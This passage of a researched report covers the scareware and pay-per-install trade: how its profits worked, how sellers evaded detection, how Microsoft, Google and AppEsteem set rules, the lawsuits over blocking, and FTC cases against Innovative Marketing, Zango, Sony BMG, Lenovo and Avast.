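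The fake antivirus firms' revenues of $0.76 to $1.35 per installation fall within the same range. But their records end in 2010, five years before these prices, and some fake antivirus programs locked the computer, while registry cleaners only nagged the user. The similarity suggests that an installation could earn back its price in many countries, but it can't show that any particular cleaner made a profit.

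In the United States, a cleaner's first sale may not have covered the price of an installation. If the cleaner cost $35 and sold at the fake antivirus rate of about 2%, each installation would bring in $0.70, less than half the American price. Renewals and phone calls like those Restoro's buyers received could make up some of the difference. If one buyer in ten also paid $300 for a technician, the average buyer would be worth $65 and the average installation $1.30. Both rates are assumptions, but they show why a seller might lose money on the software to find customers for something more expensive.

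Some utility makers left this risk to affiliates. Speedchecker offered them 30% of each subscription, and Uniblue offered 70%. An affiliate could buy installations from a network and keep the commission on any sales. This arrangement added another middleman between the maker and the user.

The trade was very large. In the second half of 2015, Google's Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites and downloads, showed more than 60 million warnings a week related to pay-per-install, about three times as many as for malware. About 35 million of these concerned downloads and 28 million web pages, so they measure attempts to distribute software, not installations.

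Kotzias and colleagues found potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) on more than half of the 3.9 million computers they studied. Among 28.6 million PUP downloads started by a digitally signed program, 24 pay-per-install services accounted for about a quarter. Another PUP had started 21.2 million of the downloads, so accepting one program often led to more. The most common PUP publisher, Perion Network, ran a pay-per-install service and had software on about a million of the computers, which ranked it 15th among all software publishers, ahead of the chip maker NVIDIA. All the computers belonged to Symantec customers, so the ranking may not hold for computers in general.

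### Nobody answered for consent

Pay-per-install split responsibility for getting the user's consent among several companies. The advertiser often didn't know how a publisher had attracted the user or what else was in the bundle. The publisher hadn't written the advertised programs. The network usually controlled the consent prompt, but it could point out that the user had clicked "accept".

Resellers, which collected traffic for the larger networks, made responsibility harder to trace. They gave website owners ready-made banners warning visitors that their Flash player was out of date, and visitors who clicked received a bundle. Bradbury describes the same deniability in fake antivirus, where the maker could claim not to know the affiliate's methods and the affiliate could disown the software.

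These companies earned nothing from a user who read the prompt and declined. A network that explained its offers clearly would have had fewer installations to sell, and its publishers could have moved to a less careful competitor. Thomas and colleagues suggest that staying profitable required a race to the bottom in deceptive tactics, including helping advertisers avoid detection by antivirus software.

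How distributors were paid also mattered. An FBI agent quoted by Bradbury explains that a distributor who receives a share of sales needs the victim's computer to keep working, at least until the victim pays. A distributor paid per installation doesn't need this and can load the computer with as many programs as possible.

### How much was left as profit

The fake antivirus records show the firms' revenue but not their profits. For pay-per-install, Kotzias and Caballero (2017), in *An Analysis of Pay-per-Install Economics Using Entity Graphs*, measured profits from the financial statements of three operations based in Spain. Each ran a pay-per-install service, published its own PUPs and managed websites that offered free downloads. One to six people controlled each operation through 15 to 32 companies, most of them shell companies with no employees.

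The three operations recorded €202.5 million in revenue, most of it from 2013 to 2015, but only €23 million in net profit, or about 11%. Much of the rest probably went to distributors. The main company of the most profitable operation spent 72% of its revenue on "advertising", which the researchers suspect included payments to its affiliates.

The same company earned far more from distributing software than from its own deceptive utilities. According to its accounts, over three years its pay-per-install service, which sold other software makers access to people's computers, brought in €83.4 million, while the utilities brought in about €45,000. Other companies in the operation may have sold utilities too, but this one accounted for 98% of the operation's revenue.

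The statements come from the companies themselves, and three Spanish operations may not be typical of the whole trade. Still, profits at all three peaked in 2013, and all three lost money in 2015, after Symantec, Microsoft and Google began treating PUPs more strictly in mid-2014. The most profitable operation's pay-per-install revenue fell from €39.4 million in 2013 to €10 million in 2015. With a margin of about 11%, a business like this can become unprofitable even if security software blocks only a minority of its installations.

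## How did they avoid detection, and how did security vendors respond?

A program that antivirus software blocks can't show anyone a warning or a payment page. Sellers of fake antivirus and unwanted software therefore disguised their programs, kept moving their websites and avoided computers where a scanner might notice them. Security vendors could safely delete an outright fake once they had found it. Programs that did delete a few files were harder to deal with, and some companies sued the vendors for blocking their software.

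### Hiding from scanners and inspectors

Because scanners recognize malware by features of its files, fake antivirus sellers kept changing those features. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that the criminal firms used custom tools to scramble their programs' code. Some groups also paid commercial services to tell them which antivirus products detected the latest version, then changed the program until few did.

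The firms' websites needed similar protection because browsers and domain registrars blocked addresses that drew complaints. The firm called AV1 bought 276 domain names and AV2 bought at least 188, so losing one did them little harm. Visitors reached only relay servers, which the firms could replace quickly. Frequently changing product names protected the firms from customers' complaints in the same way.

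The sellers also showed search engines a different page from the one victims saw. Search engines read web pages with programs called crawlers, which normally identify themselves. A seller's site gave the crawler a page full of popular search phrases, such as ones about a celebrity's death, so that the site would rank highly. It redirected people who clicked on the search result to a fake virus warning or a page that attacked their browser. The redirecting addresses soon expired, which made the campaigns harder for researchers to follow.

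Pay-per-install networks were registered companies, some with venture capital, but they offered advertisers similar help. Before showing an offer, the network's downloader could check for security products the advertiser had named and skip the offer if it found one. Thomas and colleagues found such checks in 20% of the offers they collected. These offers checked for an average of 3.6 antivirus brands, and the most common included ESET, Avast, AVG, McAfee, Avira and Symantec. The researchers searched only for known brand names, so the true share may be higher.

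Some offers also checked for virtual machines, which are simulated computers used to run suspicious programs safely. The researchers thought the likelier motive was to avoid tests, because the checks appeared alongside those for antivirus products. But an advertiser could have had an innocent reason, since a dishonest distributor might simulate thousands of computers to collect installation fees. Some programs could stay inactive for 20 days after installation, so a user who began seeing extra adverts would have had trouble connecting them to a video player installed three weeks earlier.

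The networks adapted whenever Google improved Safe Browsing. At first the service scanned only program files, so the networks put their programs in compressed archives. When Google extended the scans, the networks switched to less common archive formats and later to password-protected archives, with instructions for opening them.

Some networks also replaced their download pages quickly. Half of Outbrowse's pages lasted less than 45 minutes, and half of Amonetize's lasted less than seven hours. The median was 152 days for InstallMonetizer and 220 days for OpenCandy. Safe Browsing did not warn about all of OpenCandy's downloads, some of which complied with Google's policy, so OpenCandy had less reason to replace its pages. Outbrowse and Amonetize also controlled their own download pages, which made the pages easier to replace.

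The networks' other defence was the consent users gave by clicking buttons such as "Express Install". AppEsteem, a company that certifies consumer software, still finds installers that stretch a user's consent. Its blog describes an offer for the Opera browser inside the installer for another program, Recuva. According to the fine print, accepting Opera also meant agreeing to make it the default browser. AppEsteem argues that only Opera itself can obtain consent for that change.

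### Why "unwanted" was harder to define than "malicious"

Antivirus engines classed utilities such as registry cleaners as unwanted rather than malicious because the utilities did remove some files, although Thomas and colleagues considered their sales method nearly identical to that of fake antivirus. A security vendor can delete a password stealer without asking the user, because nobody knowingly installs one. But some people want a registry cleaner, and it does remove the entries it lists.

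Antivirus engines often disagreed about individual programs. Thomas and colleagues checked their samples with the 61 engines that VirusTotal then used. Of these, 49 flagged Uniblue's utility, 33 flagged Pro PC Cleaner, and only five flagged Speedchecker's utility, although the researchers used both Uniblue and Speedchecker as examples of sellers with vague, alarming warnings. The programs may have differed in ways the researchers didn't describe, but a seller in Uniblue's position could still point to the 12 engines that didn't flag its program.

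The label also determines how much say the user has. In 2018 Microsoft classed "unwanted software" as a form of malware, which its products remove. It put less serious cases in a separate, non-malware category called "potentially unwanted applications". For these, Microsoft now says that Windows can warn users and let them decide whether to install the program. A warning leaves the choice to the user, but it may not help someone already convinced by a false scan. Automatic removal protects that person, but it also takes the program away from people who knowingly wanted it.

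Malwarebytes, which sells software for removing malware, had to defend its decisions about which registry cleaners to list as potentially unwanted programs (PUPs). Its *Registry Cleaners* explains that it lists only some of them. It listed RegCleanPro, and the program's maker, Systweak, published a rebuttal titled "How Malwarebytes Got It All Wrong with RegClean Pro". The two companies disagreed about Microsoft's position, and each was partly right. Systweak argued that Windows itself had never had a problem with registry cleaners. Malwarebytes' *Systweak Redux* answered that Microsoft categorically does not endorse them.

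### How Microsoft and Google drew the line

In February 2016 Microsoft said that it neither endorsed cleaners and optimizers nor viewed them as unwanted or malicious. Brink (2016) reposted the statement on a Windows forum in *Cleaners ought to be clean (and clear)*. Microsoft objected to programs that gave only an error count, because this made the decision to buy "arbitrary, and fear-based, rather than rational". It began requiring cleaners to show what they had found. It also objected to cleaners that reported prefetch files as errors, since Windows creates these files to make programs load faster.

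Office Depot's scan report would have failed this test because it gave no details beyond "Malware Symptoms Found". But a cleaner could meet the requirement for detail by listing several hundred harmless registry entries, and most buyers couldn't tell that they were harmless. Microsoft already prohibited exaggerated claims about a computer's health, so the program also had to avoid overstating the entries' importance.

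Microsoft went further in January 2018. It announced that from March 1 its security products would remove programs that used "alarming or coercive messages" to pressure people into paying or doing something unnecessary. Microsoft listed three possible signs of coercion:

- The program reports errors in an exaggerated or alarming way and requires payment, or another action such as taking a survey, to fix them.
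- It suggests that nothing else will correct the errors.
- It gives the user a limited time to act.

This rule could apply even when the reported problem was real. A cleaner that correctly found a full disk might still break it by suggesting that only the paid version could help. Sellers also couldn't avoid the rule by asking for a newsletter subscription instead of money. The Register's *Windows Defender will strap pushy scareware to its ass-kicker machine* noted that sellers had about a month to change their programs before Microsoft began deleting them.

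Microsoft's current criteria are shorter. As of April 2026, they prohibit exaggerated claims about a device's health, misleading claims about files or registry entries, and alarming claims that make a fix conditional on payment or certain other actions. They no longer specifically mention deadlines or denying that other fixes exist. Microsoft could still act against a false countdown, because software must not "mislead or coerce" users and the published list isn't exhaustive.

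Microsoft's categories of potentially unwanted applications include "evasion software", which covers programs that behave differently when security products are present. The installers that checked for antivirus brands would fit this description. Another category, "poor industry reputation", covers programs that other trusted security companies detect. It lets Microsoft act on those companies' evidence, but it can spread one company's mistake to others.

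Google's *Unwanted Software Policy* covers more of the process, from the download page to removal. Software must not make misleading claims about the system before, during or after installation. It must not hide its behaviour, act differently in a virtual machine, or discourage removal by exaggerating the consequences. Users must be able to decline each program in a bundle separately.

Google also considers it deceptive to charge for software that is free elsewhere unless the seller discloses this and explains what the fee pays for. This comes close to covering a paid cleaner that does what Windows already does for free, but it's unclear whether a built-in Windows tool counts as the same software.

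*Malware and unwanted software*, Google's guidance for website owners, mentions registry cleaners by name. They must not show alarming messages about a computer's state and claim they can optimize it. Sellers also can't advertise a cleaner as free if the advertised service requires payment. Google can enforce these rules through browser warnings, search results and its advertising business, so it can act against a seller before the program is on anyone's computer.

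### Certifying sellers and naming "Deceptors"

AppEsteem tried to give sellers a reason to comply. It certifies programs that meet its requirements and publishes a list of "Deceptors", programs that break the most serious requirements. Antivirus companies can use the list to decide what to block. According to PRWeb (2018), AppEsteem identified almost 300 Deceptors in the year after March 2017, most of them system optimizers.

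After Microsoft announced its rule on coercive messages, AppEsteem spent months working out a more detailed version with security companies and sellers, which took effect in December 2018. Sellers had to be able to back up the results of a free scan and couldn't present them on gauges or meters. They could use warning colours only for immediate threats such as active malware.

If the repair was temporary or part of a subscription, the program also couldn't ask for money until it had fixed everything it showed the user. Junk files build up again, for example, so a cleaner sold by subscription first had to delete, for free, the ones it found. The user could then see whether the computer ran better before paying. This made a cleaner less of a credence good, although a user who noticed no difference still couldn't tell whether the cleaning had prevented a later problem.

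By August 2026 AppEsteem had 131 requirements, and breaking any of 57 could put a program on the Deceptor list. Under the tester instructions in AppEsteem's *ACR Compliance Skill for AI Coding Tools, and the complete ACR reference*, scan results automatically fail if they contain "problems", "errors", "obsolete" or similar words, whatever the context. Testers can apply such a rule consistently, but sellers can avoid it by choosing other words. The warning "2203 items are slowing down your PC", which Thomas and colleagues recorded in 2015, contains none of the three quoted words, though it could still fail under AppEsteem's broader ban on unsubstantiated claims about a system's health.

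An early case showed that a program could pass inspection while its customers were still deceived. AppEsteem had certified an app, but one security company continued to block it and showed AppEsteem that the app sent customers to a call centre, where staff falsely told them that their computers had viruses. AppEsteem then wrote 39 requirements for call centres. The first call centre it certified, Advanced Tech Support, had settled an FTC case in 2016 over allegedly misleading marketing. AppEsteem said that it had visited the company's offices, listened to calls and seen it change some procedures.

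In 2018, AppEsteem's *Supply Chain Accountability* announced that if an affiliate, call centre or other partner broke the most serious requirements while selling an app, AppEsteem would list both the partner and the app. The policy reduced the benefit of dividing the work among companies that could each blame another.

AppEsteem's income comes partly from the industry it judges. Certification became free in 2017, but sellers can pay for advice, electronic seals and help with disputed detections. AppEsteem reported that fewer than 8% of listed Deceptors later became paying customers. That makes it less likely that the list is mainly a way to find clients, but it doesn't show how much of the company's revenue those clients provide. The Clean Software Alliance, an industry group, collected and published complaints from blocked sellers. AppEsteem took the complaints as a sign that its list was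 working.

The list matters only if antivirus companies act on it, and AppEsteem recently had to relax a rule for this reason. AppEsteem had long required programs downloaded outside an app store to ask for consent in the installer. Then Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge replaced that request with a line on their download pages saying that anyone who downloads the browser agrees to the terms. AppEsteem expected no antivirus company to block either browser, because customers would assume the antivirus program had made a mistake and might uninstall that program. It decided that holding smaller companies to a stricter standard would be unfair. The exception doesn't cover programs that change other apps' settings, reduce security or offer additional software.

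### Who may block whom?

A seller whose software is blocked can sue the security company for lost business. In the United States, the outcome depends largely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Another part of the section protects companies that provide the technical means to restrict access to obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable" material. That provision doesn't explicitly require good faith.

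In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this protection to security software and ruled for Kaspersky. Zango offered free videos and games to people who agreed to see adverts while they browsed. Kaspersky's software classified Zango's programs as adware and blocked them. Zango had not properly argued that its software wasn't "objectionable", so the court didn't decide how broadly to interpret that word. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a security company might abuse such broad immunity to block a competitor.

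That issue arose in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, a dispute between two sellers of malware removal software. In October 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began treating two Enigma products, SpyHunter and RegHunter, as PUPs. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes wanted to take its customers. A trial court dismissed the case because of the Zango ruling, but in 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal two to one. It held that the immunity does not cover a company that blocks a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons.

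Malwarebytes had argued that Enigma's programs frightened users by presenting harmless files, such as cookies, as serious threats. The court did not decide whether this was true, because at that stage it had to assume Enigma's allegations were correct. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

The trial court dismissed the lawsuit again in 2021, this time because it considered Malwarebytes' labels opinions. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived much of the case. It held that when a security company calls a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat", it makes a factual claim that a court can test. A vaguer label such as "potentially unwanted program" is easier to defend as an opinion, so security companies take a greater legal risk when they warn users more bluntly.

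Enigma's SpyHunter and RegHunter both passed AppEsteem's review, as announced in EnigmaSoft's *SpyHunter, Anti-Malware Remediation App, Earns AppEsteem Certification* (2018) and Enigma Software Group's *RegHunter, PC Optimizer App, Passes AppEsteem's App Certification Requirements (ACRs) Including ACR-004* (2018). This doesn't show that Malwarebytes was wrong in 2016, since Enigma could have changed the programs in the following two years. Other security companies have also disagreed with AppEsteem. On a Palo Alto Networks forum, Researcher@AppEsteem asked why Palo Alto Networks flagged PCPrivacyShield, which AppEsteem had certified in January 2018.

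The limit on immunity gives honest competitors some protection, but dishonest sellers could use it too. The seller of a registry cleaner can add a basic virus scanner and claim to compete with the company that blocks it. The seller would still have to allege an anticompetitive motive convincingly, but a lawsuit can be expensive even for a defendant that eventually wins. Enigma's case was still unresolved almost seven years after it began. AppEsteem advertises help for antivirus companies that receive takedown notices from upset vendors, so these companies appear to be used to legal threats.

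### When security vendors judge their competitors

The conflict of interest extends beyond Malwarebytes and Enigma. Many antivirus companies also sell cleaners and optimizers, and use free versions to sell paid ones. AppEsteem said its talks about free scans were difficult partly because anti-malware vendors were among the companies affected. Besides the cleaners it dropped with Windows XP, Microsoft offered another in its online safety scanner until about 2008, according to Koch (2017), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum.

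Thomas and colleagues found products from four antivirus makers, AVG, Lavasoft, Comodo and Qihoo, in the pay-per-install networks. The downloaders sometimes installed these products alongside browser hijackers. None of the engines on VirusTotal flagged any of the four products, which may have been correct for the programs themselves. The researchers couldn't tell whether the makers had bought the installations or affiliates had done so without the makers' knowledge.

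Readers made a more direct accusation in the comments on gHacks' *Microsoft announces harder stance against programs with coercive messaging*. One wrote that Avast's free antivirus had just reported broken registry entries, old programs and junk files that were slowing down the computer. When the reader checked the details, the supposedly unnecessary items included a USB driver and backups made by Windows. Others asked whether Microsoft would apply the new rule to its own prompts to upgrade Windows. The comments are anonymous, but if the reader described the Avast message accurately, it resembled those that Microsoft had just prohibited.

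Security companies reply that they judge behaviour by published criteria and let sellers appeal. Tanmay Ganacharya, who managed Microsoft's security research for Windows Defender, said that developers could ask for a review and that a program would no longer be detected once it complied. Companies also share standards. McAfee's rule against misleading users about their system's health has almost the same wording as AppEsteem's, which others are allowed to reuse. Sharing rules makes it harder for one company to invent a reason to block a rival, but it gives less assurance that the rules are fair, because antivirus companies helped write them.

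Customers provide another check, since they may abandon an antivirus program that removes software they like. This protects popular products far better than small ones, as the case of Chrome and Edge shows. Few people would switch antivirus programs because theirs had wrongly blocked an obscure optimizer. Small sellers therefore most need specific reasons for a block and an appeal that someone outside the blocking company can review, but Microsoft reviews appeals of its decisions itself.

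The conflict of interest is a good reason to examine individual decisions, but a scan that invents problems is deceptive even if the company blocking it sells something similar. The more serious consequence may be that vendors leave some programs alone, because a company that uses alarming renewal notices has little reason to support a strict rule against alarming messages.

### Did unwanted software decline?

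The best figures come from Google. In 2014, before it introduced its new policies, 40% of complaints from Chrome users were about unwanted software. *Year one* (Abu Rajab, 2015) reported that the share had fallen to 20% by December 2015. Google's *Thank you and goodbye to the Chrome Cleanup Tool* (2023) put the average for the previous year at about 3%.

These are shares of all complaints, so a rise in other complaints could explain part of the fall, but it can't plausibly explain most of it. There were about 67 complaints about unwanted software for every 100 others in 2014, and about three for every 100 in the year before March 2023. If the number of complaints about unwanted software had stayed the same, other complaints would have had to increase more than twentyfold.

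Scan results also suggest that unwanted software became less common. In 2015 Google believed that one in ten Chrome users had hijacked settings or a program that inserted adverts. In February 2023, only 0.06% of the scans that users ran with Google's removal tool found known unwanted software. The two figures measure different things, and the tool could miss programs it didn't recognize. Still, Google considered the problem small enough to retire the tool.

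It's harder to say what caused the decline. Google had added browser warnings, disabled adverts that led to unwanted downloads, used unwanted software as a signal in search rankings and helped 14 million people remove deceptive extensions. Antivirus companies became stricter during the same period. Google credits both Safe Browsing and better antivirus blocking. No comparable group of users went without these measures, so the data don't show how much each one contributed.

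The losses of the three Spanish pay-per-install operations in 2015 provide some independent support, although other causes may have contributed to them.

There is no comparable before-and-after figure for Microsoft's 2018 rule. A year after it took effect, Ganacharya told The Daily Swig that tens of millions of customers had "become protected" (*Tens of millions of users said to have benefited from Redmond's anti-crapware*). Most of the blocked programs described themselves as system optimizers. Ganacharya didn't say how many people had used such programs before the rule, how many sellers had changed their messages or how many had released a new program instead.

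AppEsteem compared ways of enforcing its rules and concluded from a year of data that antivirus companies were detecting the active Deceptors on its list well, but that privately warning sellers about their violations was not enough to protect consumers. It stopped sending these warnings to sellers that had not registered in advance. AppEsteem was evaluating its own programme, but it had little to gain from reporting that the warnings had failed.

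Some sellers moved to products the rules didn't yet cover. Google strengthened reviews in its extension store because it saw unwanted software shift from ordinary programs to browser extensions. In 2022 AppEsteem warned that pressure from antivirus companies was pushing the industry towards apps that weakened users' security without clear consent. Its examples included free apps that earned money by sharing the user's internet connection with others. AppEsteem scheduled a requirement covering such apps for October 2026.

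Other sellers kept using false scans. Restoro and Reimage were still taking payments in February 2023, the month when Google's tool found almost nothing. Their warnings appeared on web pages, and they made their most expensive sales by phone, where no scanner could check what the telemarketer said.

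## What did regulators do about fraudulent sellers and well-known companies?

Unlike security software, regulators and courts can return buyers' money and stop the people behind a deceptive program from starting another company. By the mid-2000s the FTC was suing American and foreign sellers of false scans and hidden adware. It later brought cases against well-known companies whose software misused the access customers gave it.

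### Innovative Marketing

Innovative Marketing, a company incorporated in Belize with offices in Kyiv, sold WinFixer, DriveCleaner, XP Antivirus and similar programs. The FTC alleged that it had tricked more than a million people into buying them. The company told advertising networks that it was placing adverts for legitimate businesses and organizations. Hidden code in those adverts showed ordinary visitors different adverts, which took them to a page that claimed to scan their computers. The page listed many problems and urged the visitor to buy software for $39.95 or more. When one website rejected the adverts, the defendants set up sham advertising agencies to place them, according to The Register (2011).

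On December 2, 2008, a federal court in Maryland ordered the defendants to stop, froze their assets, and told web hosts and domain registrars to cut off their sites. Most of the defendants settled or never answered the lawsuit. Kristy Ross, a vice president, went to trial, so the case ended with a court's findings, unlike the cases against Office Depot and Restoro. Judge Davis (2014) wrote for the appeals court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kristy Ross* that the company had never run any scans.

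The evidence against Ross included chat logs in which she told a colleague to "add aggression" to about 30 adverts. She also ordered staff to remove the word "advertisement" from another set. The trial court calculated the award to customers using a profit statement for 2004 to 2006, which came from a Canadian lawsuit that two of the company's executives had brought against a third.

In 2012 the trial court held Ross liable for $163,167,539.95. She appealed, arguing that she should be liable only if she had actually known about the fraud. The appeals court disagreed in 2014, holding that someone who takes part in a deceptive practice, or has authority to control it, is liable if she knew or should have known about it. An executive who avoids finding out what the adverts say is therefore also liable.

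The FTC collected far less than the judgment against Ross. One executive, Marc D'Souza, and his father gave up $8.2 million, according to the FTC (2011). James Reno and his company ByteHosting, which had also taken part, gave up $116,697. These payments total about 5% of the judgment. The Los Angeles Times' *Scam Watch* (2011) reported that the FTC began sending refunds in December 2011. It sent about 320,000 checks averaging $20, for programs that had mostly cost $40 to $60. Fewer than a third of the estimated buyers received a check.

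The appeals court also let the FTC recover customers' money under a part of the law that mentions only injunctions. Other appeals courts had read the law the same way for almost thirty years, but the Supreme Court rejected this reading in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The FTC now needs other legal grounds for refunds, such as the breach of a specific rule. It accused Restoro and Reimage, for example, of violating the Telemarketing Sales Rule.

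### Adware and false spyware removers

Zango, the adware company that later lost its lawsuit against Kaspersky, monitored people's browsing to choose which pop-up adverts to show them. According to the FTC, its software reached American computers more than 70 million times and displayed more than 6.9 billion pop-ups. Distributors often hid it behind free games, screensavers and utilities. Some used security holes in browsers to install it without asking the user.

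Zango also made its software hard to remove. It used file names that resembled parts of the operating system, supplied uninstallers that didn't work, and added code that could secretly reinstall the adware. In November 2006 it agreed to give up $3 million, or about four cents per installation. It also agreed to get users' express consent before any download, label its adverts, provide a working way to uninstall, and monitor its distributors and their sub-distributors.

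Associated Press' *FTC Fines Adware Firm $3M* (2006) reported that privacy advocates called the settlement with Zango a landmark because it defined what counts as consent. But people who tested new Zango installations that month found the company still breaking several of the terms, which the FTC had not yet made final.

DirectRevenue, a competitor, settled similar charges in February 2007 for $1.5 million. Users who wanted its official uninstaller had to follow ten steps, including downloading more software and switching off any third-party firewall. The order stopped DirectRevenue from showing adverts on computers that had received its software before October 2005, unless the computer's owner agreed again. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz praised these terms but voted against the settlement because, according to the FTC, he believed it left DirectRevenue's owners with more than $20 million "from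 a business model based on deceit".

Other sellers promised protection but delivered false detections or unwanted downloads. SpyKiller and Spyware Assassin claimed to find spyware even on computers that had none (Mark, *Bogus Spyware Vendors Settle FTC Charges*, 2006). SpyKiller's operators agreed to pay about $1.9 million. Enternet Media promised protection from viruses and spam but installed malware. It agreed to pay $2 million, and a further $8.5 million judgment was suspended (Mark, *Spyware Operation Fined $2M*, 2006). A judge had frozen its assets the year before, which may have left more money to collect.

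In several cases the FTC announced a large judgment but collected almost none of it. Mark's *Spyware Operators Settles With FTC* (2006) gives the figures for Odysseus Marketing and Mailwiper, which hid downloads behind free software. The figures for the other cases come from FTC announcements about Reno and ByteHosting and about a group of Florida tech support sellers.

| Defendants | Judgment | Cash to pay | Share |
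|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseus Marketing (2006) | $1.75 million | $10,000 | 0.6% |
| Mailwiper (2006) | $1.86 million | $40,000 | 2.2% |
| Reno and ByteHosting (2009) | nearly $1.9 million | $116,697 | 6.1% |
| Florida tech support sellers (sued in 2014) | over $37 million | about $236,000 | 0.6% |

In the first three cases, the FTC suspended the rest of what the defendants owed because they said they couldn't pay. Reno would have owed the full amount if he had misrepresented his finances. A small payment doesn't show that a seller kept the profits, since the seller may already have spent most of the money on distributors and adverts, but customers lost the money either way.

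### Sony BMG's hidden software

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs containing software that limited copying. It licensed the two systems it used, XCP and MediaMax, from small suppliers. Windows normally ran a disc's software as soon as someone inserted it, so playing one of these albums on a computer started the installer.

Once installed, XCP loaded drivers that detected other programs reading the CD and sent them random noise instead of music. It protected these drivers with a rootkit, software that hides files and running programs from the operating system. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006) describes how a researcher at the Finnish security company F-Secure added the prefix "$sys$" to the name of the Windows calculator and started it. The calculator ran but disappeared from the list of running programs. Some virus writers used the same prefix within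 two weeks of the rootkit's exposure.

XCP asked buyers to accept a licence agreement that didn't mention the rootkit and stated that the software would collect no information. But *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007) reports that both systems sent Sony BMG the computer's internet address and a code for the album each time someone played it.

MediaMax installed its driver before showing the agreement and left it there even if the user declined. Halderman and Felten, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, explain why a supplier might do this. A start-up supplier had less reputation to lose than a large record company, so it could accept greater security risks. It also benefited from each additional installation, because other record companies would find widely installed software more attractive. Sony BMG would have needed to know how the product worked to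 insist on safer software.

John Guarino, who ran a two-person computer repair business in Manhattan, found the rootkit's files on several customers' machines in the summer of 2005. His antivirus software didn't flag them, and deleting them disabled the CD drive. On September 30, the day after playing a Sony BMG album, he found them on his own computer and sent his records to F-Secure. F-Secure warned Sony BMG on October 4, according to Mulligan and Perzanowski, or on October 17, according to MIT Technology Review. The supplier proposed removing the rootkit from new discs in 2006 but leaving existing discs in circulation. F-Secure held back its report while it waited for an uninstaller.

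Mark Russinovich, a software engineer in Texas, found the rootkit independently and described it on his blog on October 31. Sony BMG announced on November 11 that it would stop making discs with XCP. The first full uninstaller for XCP created a new security hole that any website could exploit.

Mulligan and Perzanowski put the cost of recalling the XCP discs at about $6.5 million. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that Sony BMG paid another $5.75 million in late 2006 to settle several cases. Sony BMG had earlier agreed to pay XCP buyers $7.50 per disc and to accept independent audits. The payments to buyers would have cost another $15.8 million if all 2.1 million had claimed them, but probably far fewer did.

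The FTC announced its own settlement in January 2007. It required Sony BMG to disclose copying limits on the packaging, get consent before installing software or collecting information, and pay up to $150 to repair a computer damaged by removing the software. A settlement with state authorities banned XCP and MediaMax by name, according to the Arizona Attorney General. In California, Sony BMG paid $750,000 in penalties and costs. *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* (2006) estimated that 450,000 Californians had bought discs covered by the state's repair refunds.

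Sales fell most where shoppers could read warnings. Van Zant's *Get Right with the Man* ranked 887th among albums on Amazon two days after Russinovich's post and 25,802nd by late November, when the recall was also under way. Sales in physical shops barely changed at first. BetaNews' *Sony BMG Sues CD Anti-Piracy Company* (2007) reported that Sony BMG later sought $12 million from MediaMax's supplier. The supplier replied that the lawsuits against Sony BMG had concerned the rootkit, which another company had made.

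### Lenovo's preinstalled adverts

In August 2014 the computer maker Lenovo began selling laptops in the United States with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program from a company called Superfish. According to the FTC, hundreds of thousands of laptops had it. When a person looked at a product on a shopping site, the program displayed adverts for similar products.

To do this on encrypted pages, VisualDiscovery placed itself between the browser and the website. A browser normally checks a site's certificate to confirm that the site is real. VisualDiscovery replaced sites' certificates with its own, which the laptop was set to trust. It could then read each page before encrypting it again for the browser. Every affected laptop used the same secret key, and the key's password was easy to guess. An attacker who obtained the key could imitate a bank's website without triggering a warning.

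VisualDiscovery could see anything a user sent to a secure site, including passwords. According to JD Supra, the data it passed on to Superfish was browsing information. Lenovo said it knew of no outsider who had exploited the security hole. The FTC's acting chair, Maureen Ohlhausen, said customers had not been adequately notified of VisualDiscovery's access or properly consented to it.

Customers complained about the adverts on Lenovo's forum, and in February 2015 outside security researchers publicly explained the danger. Lenovo stopped shipping the program that month, although some states said shops were still selling affected laptops in June, according to *Lenovo to pay $3.5M in settlement over preloaded software* (2017).

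In September 2017, Lenovo paid $3.5 million in a settlement with 32 states and the FTC. Assuming the program was on 500,000 laptops, this was $7 per laptop. The FTC order also requires Lenovo to maintain a security programme for 20 years, with an independent assessment every two years, and to get customers' express consent for certain preinstalled software.

### Avast's sale of browsing data

Avast makes one of the most widely used free antivirus programs. An antivirus program that warns about dangerous websites has to check which sites a person visits, and Avast collected this information through its antivirus software and browser extensions. From 2014 until January 2020, its subsidiary Jumpshot sold the data to other companies, more than a hundred according to the FTC.

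Avast had advertised some of these products as protection against online tracking and said that any data it shared would be anonymous and combined with other users' data. The FTC alleged that Jumpshot instead sold detailed records with a persistent identifier for each browser, which could let buyers link the records to particular people.

Wladimir Palant, a software developer, reported in October 2019 that Avast's extensions were sending back far more browsing data than they needed. In January 2020 journalists at Motherboard and PCMag used leaked documents to show how Jumpshot sold it. Avast announced within days that it would close Jumpshot. In February 2024 the FTC announced a settlement under which Avast would pay $16.5 million and stop selling browsing data from its products for advertising.

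VisualDiscovery added unnecessary security risks to laptops, but Avast's products had a good reason to check web addresses. Avast deceived users about what it did with that information afterwards. Users could have inspected every permission on their computers without learning that Jumpshot was selling their data.

### How long each case took

The order date in the table is the date the FTC announced a settlement or, for Innovative Marketing, the date the court halted the scheme. "Exposed" means someone outside the company publicly described the practice. Where the starting date is uncertain, the delay is a minimum or a range.

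| Case | Harm began by | Exposed | Order | First harm to order | Exposure to order | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovative Marketing | 2004 | Unclear | Dec 2008 | 4 to 5 years | Unclear | About $8.3 million collected |
| Zango | Unclear | Unclear | Nov 2006 | Unclear | Unclear | $3 million |
| DirectRevenue | Sep 2005 | Unclear | Feb 2007 | At least 1 year 4 months | Unclear | $1.5 million |
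| Sony BMG | Jan 2005 | Oct 2005 | Jan 2007 | 2 years | 1 year 3 months | $5.75 million, plus customer refunds |
| Lenovo | Aug 2014 | Feb 2015 | Sep 2017 | 3 years 1 month | 2 years 7 months | $3.5 million |
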